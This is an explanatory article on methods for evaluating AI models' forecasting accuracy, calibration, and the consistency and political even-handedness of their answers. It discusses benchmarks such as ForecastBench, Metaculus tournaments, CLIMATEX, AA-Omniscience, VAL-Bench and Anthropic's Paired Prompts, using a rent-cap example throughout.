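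Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well. ForecastBench now converts its scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what somebody would get by always answering 50 per cent:

$$\text{index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right)\times 100$$

A forecaster who repeated the market price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Ordinary models run by ForecastBench itself typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50 per cent to every question. With the price they reached 68.1, so they would have done better to copy it unchanged. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, which means the crowd considered them nearly settled.

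Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. The test put entrants at a disadvantage because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while they had seen a price from ten days earlier. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no entry significantly beat the market. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did. Dominus defends considering those two alone on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That defence is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had come top of the same leaderboard.

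The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same months. The site hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them, though bots may still find market prices on the web. The site combines the ten best bots into one team and ten professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

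| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, showed a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Professionals still took the top four individual places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus as evidence against parity, and the two 2026 tournaments have largely removed that support. Some sceptics have also changed their minds. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political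 questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

The best AI systems therefore probably forecast about as well as skilled people on short-range questions with clear outcomes. These systems are purpose-built to search the news and often pool several models, so people who ask an ordinary chatbot about rent caps shouldn't expect the same accuracy. The forecasting questions also leave out much of what people argue about. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. ForecastBench also uses a yes-or-no format, so it can't test estimates of how large an effect a policy would have.

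### Experiments and policy trials

Experiments can test claims about cause. If researchers assign housing vouchers by lottery and the winners are less often homeless a year later, the vouchers are the likely reason. Researchers can score a model on how closely it predicts the size of that difference before it sees the result. A correct forecast of a single event doesn't test cause, because construction may fall after a rent cap for unrelated reasons.

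Evaluators often score many such predictions by correlating them with the measured effects, but this can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts that three messages will shift support for a policy by 8, 6 and 2 percentage points, and the true shifts are 4, 3 and 1. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is double the true shift. The predictions correctly identify the most effective message, but they are a poor guide to whether any of the messages is worth paying for. Evaluators should also report the average error in percentage points.

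Published experiments make a poor test because a model's training data may include the results. If a model correctly predicts which arguments worked best in the chatbot experiments during the 2024 US election, for example, it may be reproducing the published answer. Evaluators can avoid this problem by collecting predictions before a study's results are released, or by using unpublished results.

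The answer key is also uncertain. If a programme's true effect is 2 points but a small trial happens to measure −1, a model that predicted 2 will look wrong. Some policies are also hard to test with randomised trials. A city could cap rents in randomly chosen buildings and compare them with the rest, but the cap might push tenants and investors towards the uncapped buildings, so the comparison would miss part of the effect of a citywide cap. Results from one city may also not hold in another with more land to build on.

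### The consensus of experts

Where no trial is possible, evaluators can score answers against what specialists agree on. This is often the only standard for scoring broad causal claims, such as whether rent controls usually reduce construction, for which evaluators would be able to use Kholodilin's review of the studies. Scoring is easier in fields like climate science, where assessments attach a level of confidence to each main finding.

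Agreement among experts doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the specialists were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters. Expertise may help more in explaining the past than in predicting the next three years, but the result is a reason to score answers against the actual outcome, rather than expert agreement, whenever the outcome will be known in time.

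Scoring against a consensus also rewards a model for repeating the textbook view and penalizes it for relying on a good new study that contradicts that view. Experts' advice can contain their values as well as evidence. For example, "Most economists oppose rent control" reflects both their view of the evidence, such as whether rent control reduces construction, and how they weigh a tenant's security against a newcomer's rent. A model that weighs the tenant's and newcomer's interests differently has not made a factual error.

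### What a correct answer leaves open

As with the rent cap, accurate facts and predictions do not settle the value judgement. People could accept a model's figures for how many eligible voters an identification rule would turn away and how many fraudulent votes it would stop, and still disagree about the rule.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was good. Good Judgment describes a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market's accuracy, and its explanation for one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An analyst who reached the same probability by studying the Federal Reserve's statements for a week would have received the same Brier score.

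## Is the model as sure as it should be?

A good Brier score depends on telling likely events from unlikely ones and on stating percentages that match how often those events happen. Calibration is only the second of these, so a model can be fairly accurate and badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about voting rules, says it is 99 per cent sure of each answer, and gets 71 right. Its stated confidence doesn't help a voter decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

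Calibration, like accuracy, can be measured only on questions whose answers can be checked. Researchers can score a model's forecast that construction has a 90 per cent chance of falling, but not its statement "I am 90 per cent sure that the city should cap rents", because nobody can count how often such statements come true.

### Expected calibration error and the parts of the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, for example 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on. In each bin they compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, a paper on forecasting with language models, give the formula as

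$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, *p̄_b* is their average stated probability, and *ȳ_b* is the share that came true.

Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 20 cities will adopt a rent cap. It gives ten cities an 80 per cent chance, and six of them adopt one. It gives the other ten a 30 per cent chance, and three adopt one. Then

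$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.80-0.60| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.30-0.30| = 0.10$$

Nine of the 20 cities adopted a cap, so somebody who had said 45 per cent for every city would have had a perfect ECE of zero. Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows what ECE misses:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

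The new symbol, *ȳ*, is the share of all the events that happened, here 0.45. The split is exact when every forecast in a bin is the same number, as in this example:

$$0.245 = 0.02 - 0.0225 + 0.2475$$

*Reliability* is the penalty for miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. The entire 0.02 penalty comes from the ten cities where the model assigned a probability of 80 per cent when it should have assigned 60 per cent.

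*Resolution* is the credit for separating likely cases from unlikely ones. The two groups adopted caps at rates of 60 and 30 per cent, each 15 points from the overall rate, so the resolution is 0.15², or 0.0225.

*Uncertainty* depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts these 20 cities. It equals the Brier score of someone who says 45 per cent every time, which is 0.2475. The model scored 0.245, only slightly better, because its overconfidence cancelled nearly all the improvement it gained from sorting the cities. If it had said 60 per cent instead of 80, it would have scored 0.225.

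Twenty forecasts are too few to show that the model is overconfident, though. ECE can't go below zero, so chance can only raise it for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If such a forecaster gave these same 20 probabilities, its ECE would average about 0.10 by chance alone.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, cite earlier research that found these numbers systematically too high, especially on harder questions. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that with a reasoning model, the timing of the request also matters. Before the model reasons, its confidence should match how often it would get the question right over many attempts. Afterwards, it should match the chance that the particular answer it wrote is right. For example, if a model answers a question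 about housing law correctly in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before reasoning should be 60 per cent. Its confidence afterwards should be much higher if its reasoning was sound and much lower if it was muddled.

Most users see a model's uncertainty as verbal hedges such as "probably". To score these hedges, a researcher has to convert each one into a number, and the score depends on the numbers chosen. The words can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ended the prompt with the opening words of an answer. The model was right 47 per cent of the time after tentative openings such as "I think", and 40 per cent after confident ones such as "I'm certain".

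A researcher can also ask the same question many times and treat agreement as confidence, so that 14 yeses in 20 attempts count as 70 per cent. This method can be used with any model, but it can badly overstate confidence in forecasts. If construction has a 70 per cent chance of falling, "it will fall" is the answer more likely to be right, so a good model might give it in all 20 attempts, which would count as 100 per cent confidence. The level of agreement also depends on the temperature setting.

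Finally, software can read the probability that the model assigned to the token "yes". That takes one run instead of 20. But the providers of many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and a model can express one answer in several ways ("Yes", "It should"), which splits the probability between them. After a long reasoning trace, the probability may also be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. If the trace ends with "so the answer is yes", the next token is almost certain to be "yes", however weak the argument was.

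### Predicting how sure climate scientists are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, ends many sentences in its reports with a label such as "(high confidence)", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues took 300 sentences from CLIMATEX, a collection of 8,094 such sentences from the panel's sixth assessment, hid their labels and asked models to supply the missing labels. There were four possible labels, from low to very high, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right.

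| Who or what chose the labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other CLIMATEX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model | 44.0% |
| Three college-educated people with no expertise in climate | 36.2% |

With 300 sentences, each model's score has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so Gemini's lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. Three people are also too few to represent the public.

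The researchers then varied how many tokens another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could use for thinking. It got 41.7 per cent of the labels right with no thinking and 45 per cent with a limit of between 64 and 192 tokens. Its score fell to 35.7 per cent at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7 per cent at the maximum of 24,576. To measure overconfidence, the researchers coded the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model's average was 6 per cent too high with no thinking and 21.3 per cent too high at 384 tokens.

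A second test used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. The excess rose from 15.6 per cent without thinking to 35.6 per cent at 320 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning harms calibration, and that access to information matters more than reasoning.

The conclusion about search is the weaker one. The IPCC's reports are online, and each label comes right after its sentence, so a model with web search may have found the sentence and copied the label. The paper describes no attempt to keep the reports out of the search results. A retest could block the reports, or use sentences from one that the IPCC has not yet published.

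The models could also pick up cues from the wording. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to label all 300 sentences at once, it returned a message that the task was too long and eventually wrote a short program instead. The program assigned "high" to sentences containing "very likely" and "medium" to those containing "suggest". It labelled 40.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, more than the three people did, without using any knowledge of the climate.

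Agreeing with the experts' labels is also different from being calibrated. The IPCC uses "high confidence" to describe the state of the evidence, not to predict that a fixed share of such sentences will prove true. The models also gave no estimate of how likely their own answers were to be correct. Suppose a model picks "high" where the experts chose "medium", but gives its choice only a 40 per cent chance of being correct. The study counts this as overconfidence, although the model is well calibrated if about 40 per cent of such choices are correct. A direct test would ask models for this probability and compare it with the share of labels they get right.

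Averages can also hide errors. Llama 3 8B got 59 per cent of the labels wrong but had almost no overall bias (−0.001 on the three-point scale), because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The study measures only how well a model knows what experts think of the evidence, but this is useful because a chatbot that presents a tentative finding as settled misleads its readers.

### Direct and chain-of-thought prompts

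Forecasts with known outcomes give a more direct test. Liu and colleagues built a forecasting system and compared it with simpler methods, including asking for a probability with a direct prompt or a chain-of-thought prompt. They tested three older models on 128 questions from each of eight forecasting question sets. The table gives the change in ECE, in percentage points, from the direct prompt to the chain-of-thought prompt. A negative number means calibration improved.

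| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Metaculus | −8.1 | −8.5 | −8.4 |
| Polymarket | −2.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Future-as-Label (mixed topics) | +1.3 | −8.8 | −4.0 |
| Clinical trials | −0.7 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| FOReCAst (mixed topics) | +4.1 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Golf | −8.5 | +9.3 | +3.0 |
| KalshiBench | −3.5 | −1.3 | +4.1 |

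Calibration improved in 14 of the 24 comparisons and got worse in nine, with one tie. The average ECE fell only from 16.8 to 15.5 points. On the Metaculus questions, all three models improved by about 8 points, while on golf, one model improved by 8.5 and another got worse by 9.3. Testing on only one of these sets could have shown either a clear benefit or clear harm.

Many of the smaller changes are probably noise. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 128 forecasts evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 9 points by chance. Both prompts used the same questions, so some of this chance error cancels out in the comparison, but a change of one or two points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

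Better calibration didn't always mean better forecasts, either, so calibration error alone isn't enough to choose a prompt. On the Polymarket questions, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 20.0 to 17.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy from 70 to 64 per cent and worsened the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.249.

Adjusting the numbers afterwards sometimes helped more than changing the prompt. One method, temperature scaling, uses questions with known answers to choose a single number *T*, then divides the log-odds of every later forecast by it:

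$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *T* = 2, a forecast of 80 per cent becomes 67 per cent, and one of 30 per cent becomes 40 per cent. No forecast crosses 50 per cent, so yes-or-no accuracy stays the same. On the last four sets in the table, scaling with *T* = 2 cut DeepSeek-V3's average ECE from 14.0 to 6.6 points, while the chain-of-thought prompt raised it to 16.3.

But one number can't correct every kind of error. In the example of the 20 cities, *T* = 2 would largely correct the 80 per cent forecasts but spoil the 30 per cent forecasts, which were right. An adjustment can also fail on new questions. Temperature scaling raised GPT-4o-mini's ECE on the Metaculus questions from 22.3 to 24.0 points, and a related method called Platt scaling more than doubled DeepSeek-V3's average error on the same four sets.

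### Reasoning effort

The CLIMATEX test of thinking budgets used one model from 2025. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, at low, medium and high effort where the settings allowed it. They asked 400 questions about health, personality, jobs and pay, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. For each, the model gave an estimate and a range it was 95 per cent sure contained the true value.

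A well-calibrated model's ranges would contain the truth 95 per cent of the time, but these models' ranges contained it between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. The choice of model made a large difference. The share was 42.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At higher effort the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but the share of ranges containing the truth, pooled across models, did not change significantly.

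Comparing effort levels is hard because models don't answer the same questions at each level. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8 per cent of questions at low effort because it used up its budget first. Its median error was 5.9 per cent on the few it answered, and 24.2 per cent at high effort, when it answered everything. Hobor and colleagues say accuracy appears to fall at high effort because the questions the model answered at low effort were easier.

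They also tried web search on a smaller set of questions, and it made the estimates worse overall. Gemini 3 Pro's median error rose by 77 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 140 per cent. The researchers had chosen statistics that nobody had published in that exact form, so there was no figure to copy. This fits the suspicion that search did so well on CLIMATEX because it found the labels, although the models and tasks also differed.

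As with forecasts, a statistical correction worked better than more thinking. Hobor and colleagues used 30 per cent of the answers to work out how much to widen the models' ranges, then widened the rest by the same factor. Suppose a model estimates 40 per cent, with a range of 35 to 45, and its earlier estimates were usually within three range-widths of the truth. The corrected range is 10 to 70, or 30 points either side of the estimate. After this correction, most models' ranges contained the truth nearly 95 per cent of the time. But a range that wide is much less useful for planning, and the correction holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to fit it.

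Hiremath and Hiremath propose that longer reasoning could raise confidence without improving the answer if a model settles on an answer early and then writes sentences that support it. Their experiment can't confirm this. They used 47 trick questions and could compare effort levels for only one small model. They report that its ECE fell to 0.015 at the highest effort, but also that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level. These figures can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

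The evidence on effort is therefore mixed. Thinking briefly seems to have made one model more overconfident about climate labels and cancer risks, but more effort neither fixed nor clearly worsened the overconfidence of nine newer models. There is little reason to expect that turning up the effort setting will make a model's percentages more trustworthy.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also show how sure it is by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right:

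$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, on the version of the test in use in September 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so later rates aren't directly comparable.

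Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8 per cent, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 per cent at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong and declined or partly answered 9 per cent. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent. Its scores at the two effort settings below the maximum imply almost the same rate.

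The hallucination rate ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model answers only when it is 80 per cent sure, and 80 per cent of its answers are right. If it answers 60 questions out of 100 and declines the other 40, it gets 48 right and 12 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated on the questions it answered, yet its hallucination rate is 23 per cent, because it answered 12 of the 52 questions it didn't get right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

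The questions also cover general and professional knowledge, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and each has a known answer. A model that answers "I don't know" to an obscure legal question may still give a 95 per cent chance that construction will fall after a rent cap. Only a test on such forecasts can show whether the model is overconfident in them.

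## Do its answers stay the same and fit together?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer to "Should the city cap rents?" is consistent, even though they can't score it for accuracy or calibration. They can also test for coherence, meaning whether the model's answers to related questions obey logic and probability theory. There are four common tests, and a failure means something different in each.

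| Test | Example | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Send "Should the city cap rents?" 20 times | Any single answer is partly luck |
| Reword it | "Would a limit on rents be good for the city?" | The verdict depends on phrasing |
| Ask from the opposite side | Ask for the case for a cap, then the case against | The model's position follows the request, or one side gets worse help |
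| Check related answers | Ask how likely the cap is to pass, and how likely it is to pass and reduce building | At least one of the probabilities is wrong |

### Repeating the question

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first results, published in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers marked the answers on five criteria, including consistency. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

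Answers can change from day to day because the model's random sampling gives a different result, the company has updated the model, or a web search has found new pages. The facts may also have changed, in which case the answer should change too. A researcher can isolate the effect of randomness by sending the same question 20 times within an hour. Full Fact also counted different answers to differently worded questions as inconsistency, so some of the failures it recorded may come from wording rather than repetition.

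*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often eight models changed their answers across repeated runs of a test covering 119 positions. Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent for runs of different models. For comparison, a model that endorses a rent cap in nine runs out of ten would give different answers in 18 per cent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

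The rate of changed answers varied widely by model, from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's rate is about as high as the average disagreement between different models, so a single run would be weak evidence of whether its views differ from another model's. All eight models gave the same answer every time on 53 of the positions.

When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a change in direction matters more than a change in strength. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sent each prompt to ten models five times. It reported the gap between each prompt's highest and lowest stance scores, averaged across prompts, and the contradiction rate, which is the share of prompts whose answers landed on both sides of neutral. On one group of prompts that asked for free text, Mistral Large's average gap was 0.40 points, but only 2.6 per cent of the prompts produced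 a contradiction, so its answers usually changed in strength rather than direction.

Researchers can make a model look more stable by setting the temperature to 0. This helps them study the effects of wording without random noise, but it doesn't show what answers people get from a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature.

### Rewording it

Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, tested models on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing policies, so they could choose a neutral answer but couldn't support both policies. Both large and small models rarely chose the neutral answer and were often incoherent. Where they did take stances, they agreed remarkably closely with one another.

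A scale like this makes one kind of incoherence easy to detect. Suppose 1 means "keep the nuclear plants" and 5 means "close them". If a researcher swaps the two ends, an answer of 2 should become 4, or in general, 6 minus the first answer. If a model answers 2 both times, its first answer leans towards keeping the plants and its second towards closing them, probably because the model is biased towards whichever option comes first.

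*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real political text, which is messier than a questionnaire. The study uses 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries, and presents each post to nine models with seven different prompts. Five are multiple-choice questions about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. The other two ask the model to reply to the politician or to share the post with a comment, and a separate model classifies the stance of the resulting text.

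The researchers first checked whether at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched and none took the opposite side. They then compared that stance with the stances in the reply and the comment. They called a case inconsistent if support and opposition both appeared, or if no two of the three methods gave the same stance. They found such cases, and note that the limited context and informal language of posts can make their meaning hard to interpret.

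Osman and colleagues left the inconsistent cases out of their totals for support and opposition. Those totals therefore cover only posts on which a model's stance stayed the same. On other posts, a model's answer may depend on how the user asks. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the classifier. When people checked 35 replies and 35 comments, it had classified 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments correctly. If the classifier mistakes support for opposition even once, it can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

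Older results were more favourable. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found their answers relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. But Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* reports that consistency in that study fell as topics became more controversial, and that answers were less stable on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving. This may explain much of the difference from Nikolaev's results, since Nikolaev chose only actively debated issues. A test that includes many uncontroversial topics will make a model look more consistent than it is on topics like rent caps or immigration.

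High average agreement can also hide changes in an individual model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. With all models combined, answers to the original and reworded items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. Yet rewording substantially changed some estimates of how far a model's position shifted between languages. Small changes on several items can add up if they are all in the same political direction.

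Translation can affect answers more than the choice of model does. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had models write arguments on both sides of various topics and used those texts to locate each model's neutral point. The neutral points varied about three times as much between languages as between models. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so researchers can't remove it by subtracting a fixed lean for each language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting methods shifted some positions but not others.

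A rewording test is fair only if the new version means the same thing as the original. "Should the city freeze rents?" and "Should the city limit yearly rent increases?" describe different policies, and someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second. Even when the meaning is the same, a worse score on reworded questions does not prove that a model had memorised the originals. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which models got the original question wrong but a paraphrase right.

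### Asking from the opposite side

A model that answers yes to "Do you approve of the rent cap?" should answer no to "Do you oppose the rent cap?" Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that models often break this rule. The cause is hard to identify from one pair of questions, because the model might favour the word "yes", the option printed first, or a verdict of approval. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the answer words and their order as well as the question.

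Two larger tests ask for whole arguments from opposite sides, but they reward different behaviour. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) rewards a model for holding one position. Its prompts come from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals". A language model discarded the sections without a real dispute and turned each of the rest into two prompts that begin with "Explain why", which produced 114,745 pairs. One pair asks the tested model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers, and why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development.

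A model grader compares the two responses and gives them a score *s* from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. The benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\bar{s}+2)\times 100}{4}$$

A model scores low if one response says that sweatshops trap workers in exploitation and the other calls them a stepping stone out of poverty. It scores high if it takes the same position both times, whether that is condemning sweatshops, defending them or staying neutral. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 69, and GPT-5's chat version scored 19. The researchers also wrote a set of responses to be fully consistent. People scored this set at 99 but the grader gave it only 82, so the best models are closer to the practical maximum than their scores suggest.

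A low score is hard to interpret because the prompt tells the model what to argue. Someone preparing for a debate may want a strong case for each side, and a model that supplies both has followed its instructions. But a low score does mean that a reader can't infer a stable view from either essay.

Anthropic's test, called Paired Prompts, rewards a model for helping both sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test produces three scores:

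- *Even-handedness* compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
- *Opposing perspectives* is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side, for example with caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals* is the share of requests that the model declines.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94. Anthropic treats these four scores as similar. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Llama also refused most often, at 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Opus and almost none for Grok.

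Anthropic tested its own models against its competitors' and used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Other model graders gave broadly similar results, though they did not always agree on individual pairs. The difference in settings is a bigger concern. Claude ran with its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), which told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so this difference might explain part of GPT-5's lower score. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with matched settings.

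Anthropic also tests its models before each launch. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference of a point or two at this level is weak evidence of which model is fairer. The 2025 test mainly covered American politics and used one short prompt at a time, so a high score doesn't show that a model would treat Swedish parties equally or stay balanced over a long conversation.

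Three models appear in both tests, although the versions and settings of GPT-5 may differ.

| Model | Holding one position (VAL-Bench, out of 100) | Helping both sides equally (Paired Prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 89% |

GPT-5 easily beats Llama on one test and loses to it on the other. A model that writes equally forceful essays for and against rent caps would do well on Paired Prompts and badly on VAL-Bench. Opus does well on both, possibly because it adds more caveats. It acknowledged the other side in 46 per cent of its responses, the highest share in Anthropic's test. Essays arguing opposite sides can express much the same balanced view if both include many caveats.

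Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Of the 16 studies that Kholodilin counted, a model can cite 11 when asked to argue that rent control reduces construction, but only one when asked to argue that it increases construction. Two accurate essays would therefore offer unequal evidence and might lose marks for it, while two essays citing equally impressive invented studies could pass.

### Checking related answers against logic

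Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that the rent cap passes. In a separate conversation, it gives a 70 per cent chance that the cap passes and construction falls. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it happens only if the first does.

Someone who bet using these numbers could be made to lose money whatever happened. If each probability is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens, the bettor would buy a ticket on "the cap passes and building falls" from a bookmaker for 0.70 and sell the bookmaker a ticket on "the cap passes" for 0.60. The bettor would lose at least 0.10 in every outcome.

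| Outcome | Model collects | Model pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap passes, building falls | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Cap passes, building doesn't fall | 0 | 1 | −1.10 |
| Cap doesn't pass | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The model is guaranteed to lose at least 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The mistake also makes the forecasts less accurate. If the model had said 65 per cent both times, its average Brier score for the two forecasts would have been better in every case, falling from 0.125 to 0.1225 if the cap passes and building falls, from 0.325 to 0.2725 if only the cap passes, and from 0.425 to 0.4225 if the cap fails. Only the average is guaranteed to improve, so one of the two forecasts can still get worse. If the cap fails, 60 per cent was a better forecast of its chances than 65. The logical check also doesn't show which of the original numbers was wrong. The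 model might have been right about the 70 per cent and far too low on the cap's chances.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) applies checks like this to subjects such as philosophy and the future of AI, where answers are hard to verify. Its dataset, ACCoRD, contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. A constraint is a rule that a model's answers to two or more questions should satisfy. Some concern probabilities, as in the rent example, and others concern preferences. For example, if a model prefers a rent cap to housing vouchers, vouchers to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a rent cap, its preferences go in a circle, so it can't rank the three policies.

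A language model wrote the constraints and software checked them, but the researchers' index counts only the 567 that they reviewed and approved. The review matters because a faulty constraint could make a coherent model look incoherent. The best models were still well below the maximum score on ACCoRD in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model's answers to a set of questions are inconsistent, people shouldn't by default trust its reasoning on that set. However, they give consistency only a fifth of the weight in their index, and three-fifths to how well a model judges arguments.

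Forecasts let researchers test whether greater consistency comes with greater accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues reported in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. This is useful because researchers can check consistency immediately, while they can't calculate a Brier score until they know the outcome. But the correlation could arise because stronger models do better at both, so it doesn't show that making a model's forecasts more consistent will make them more accurate.

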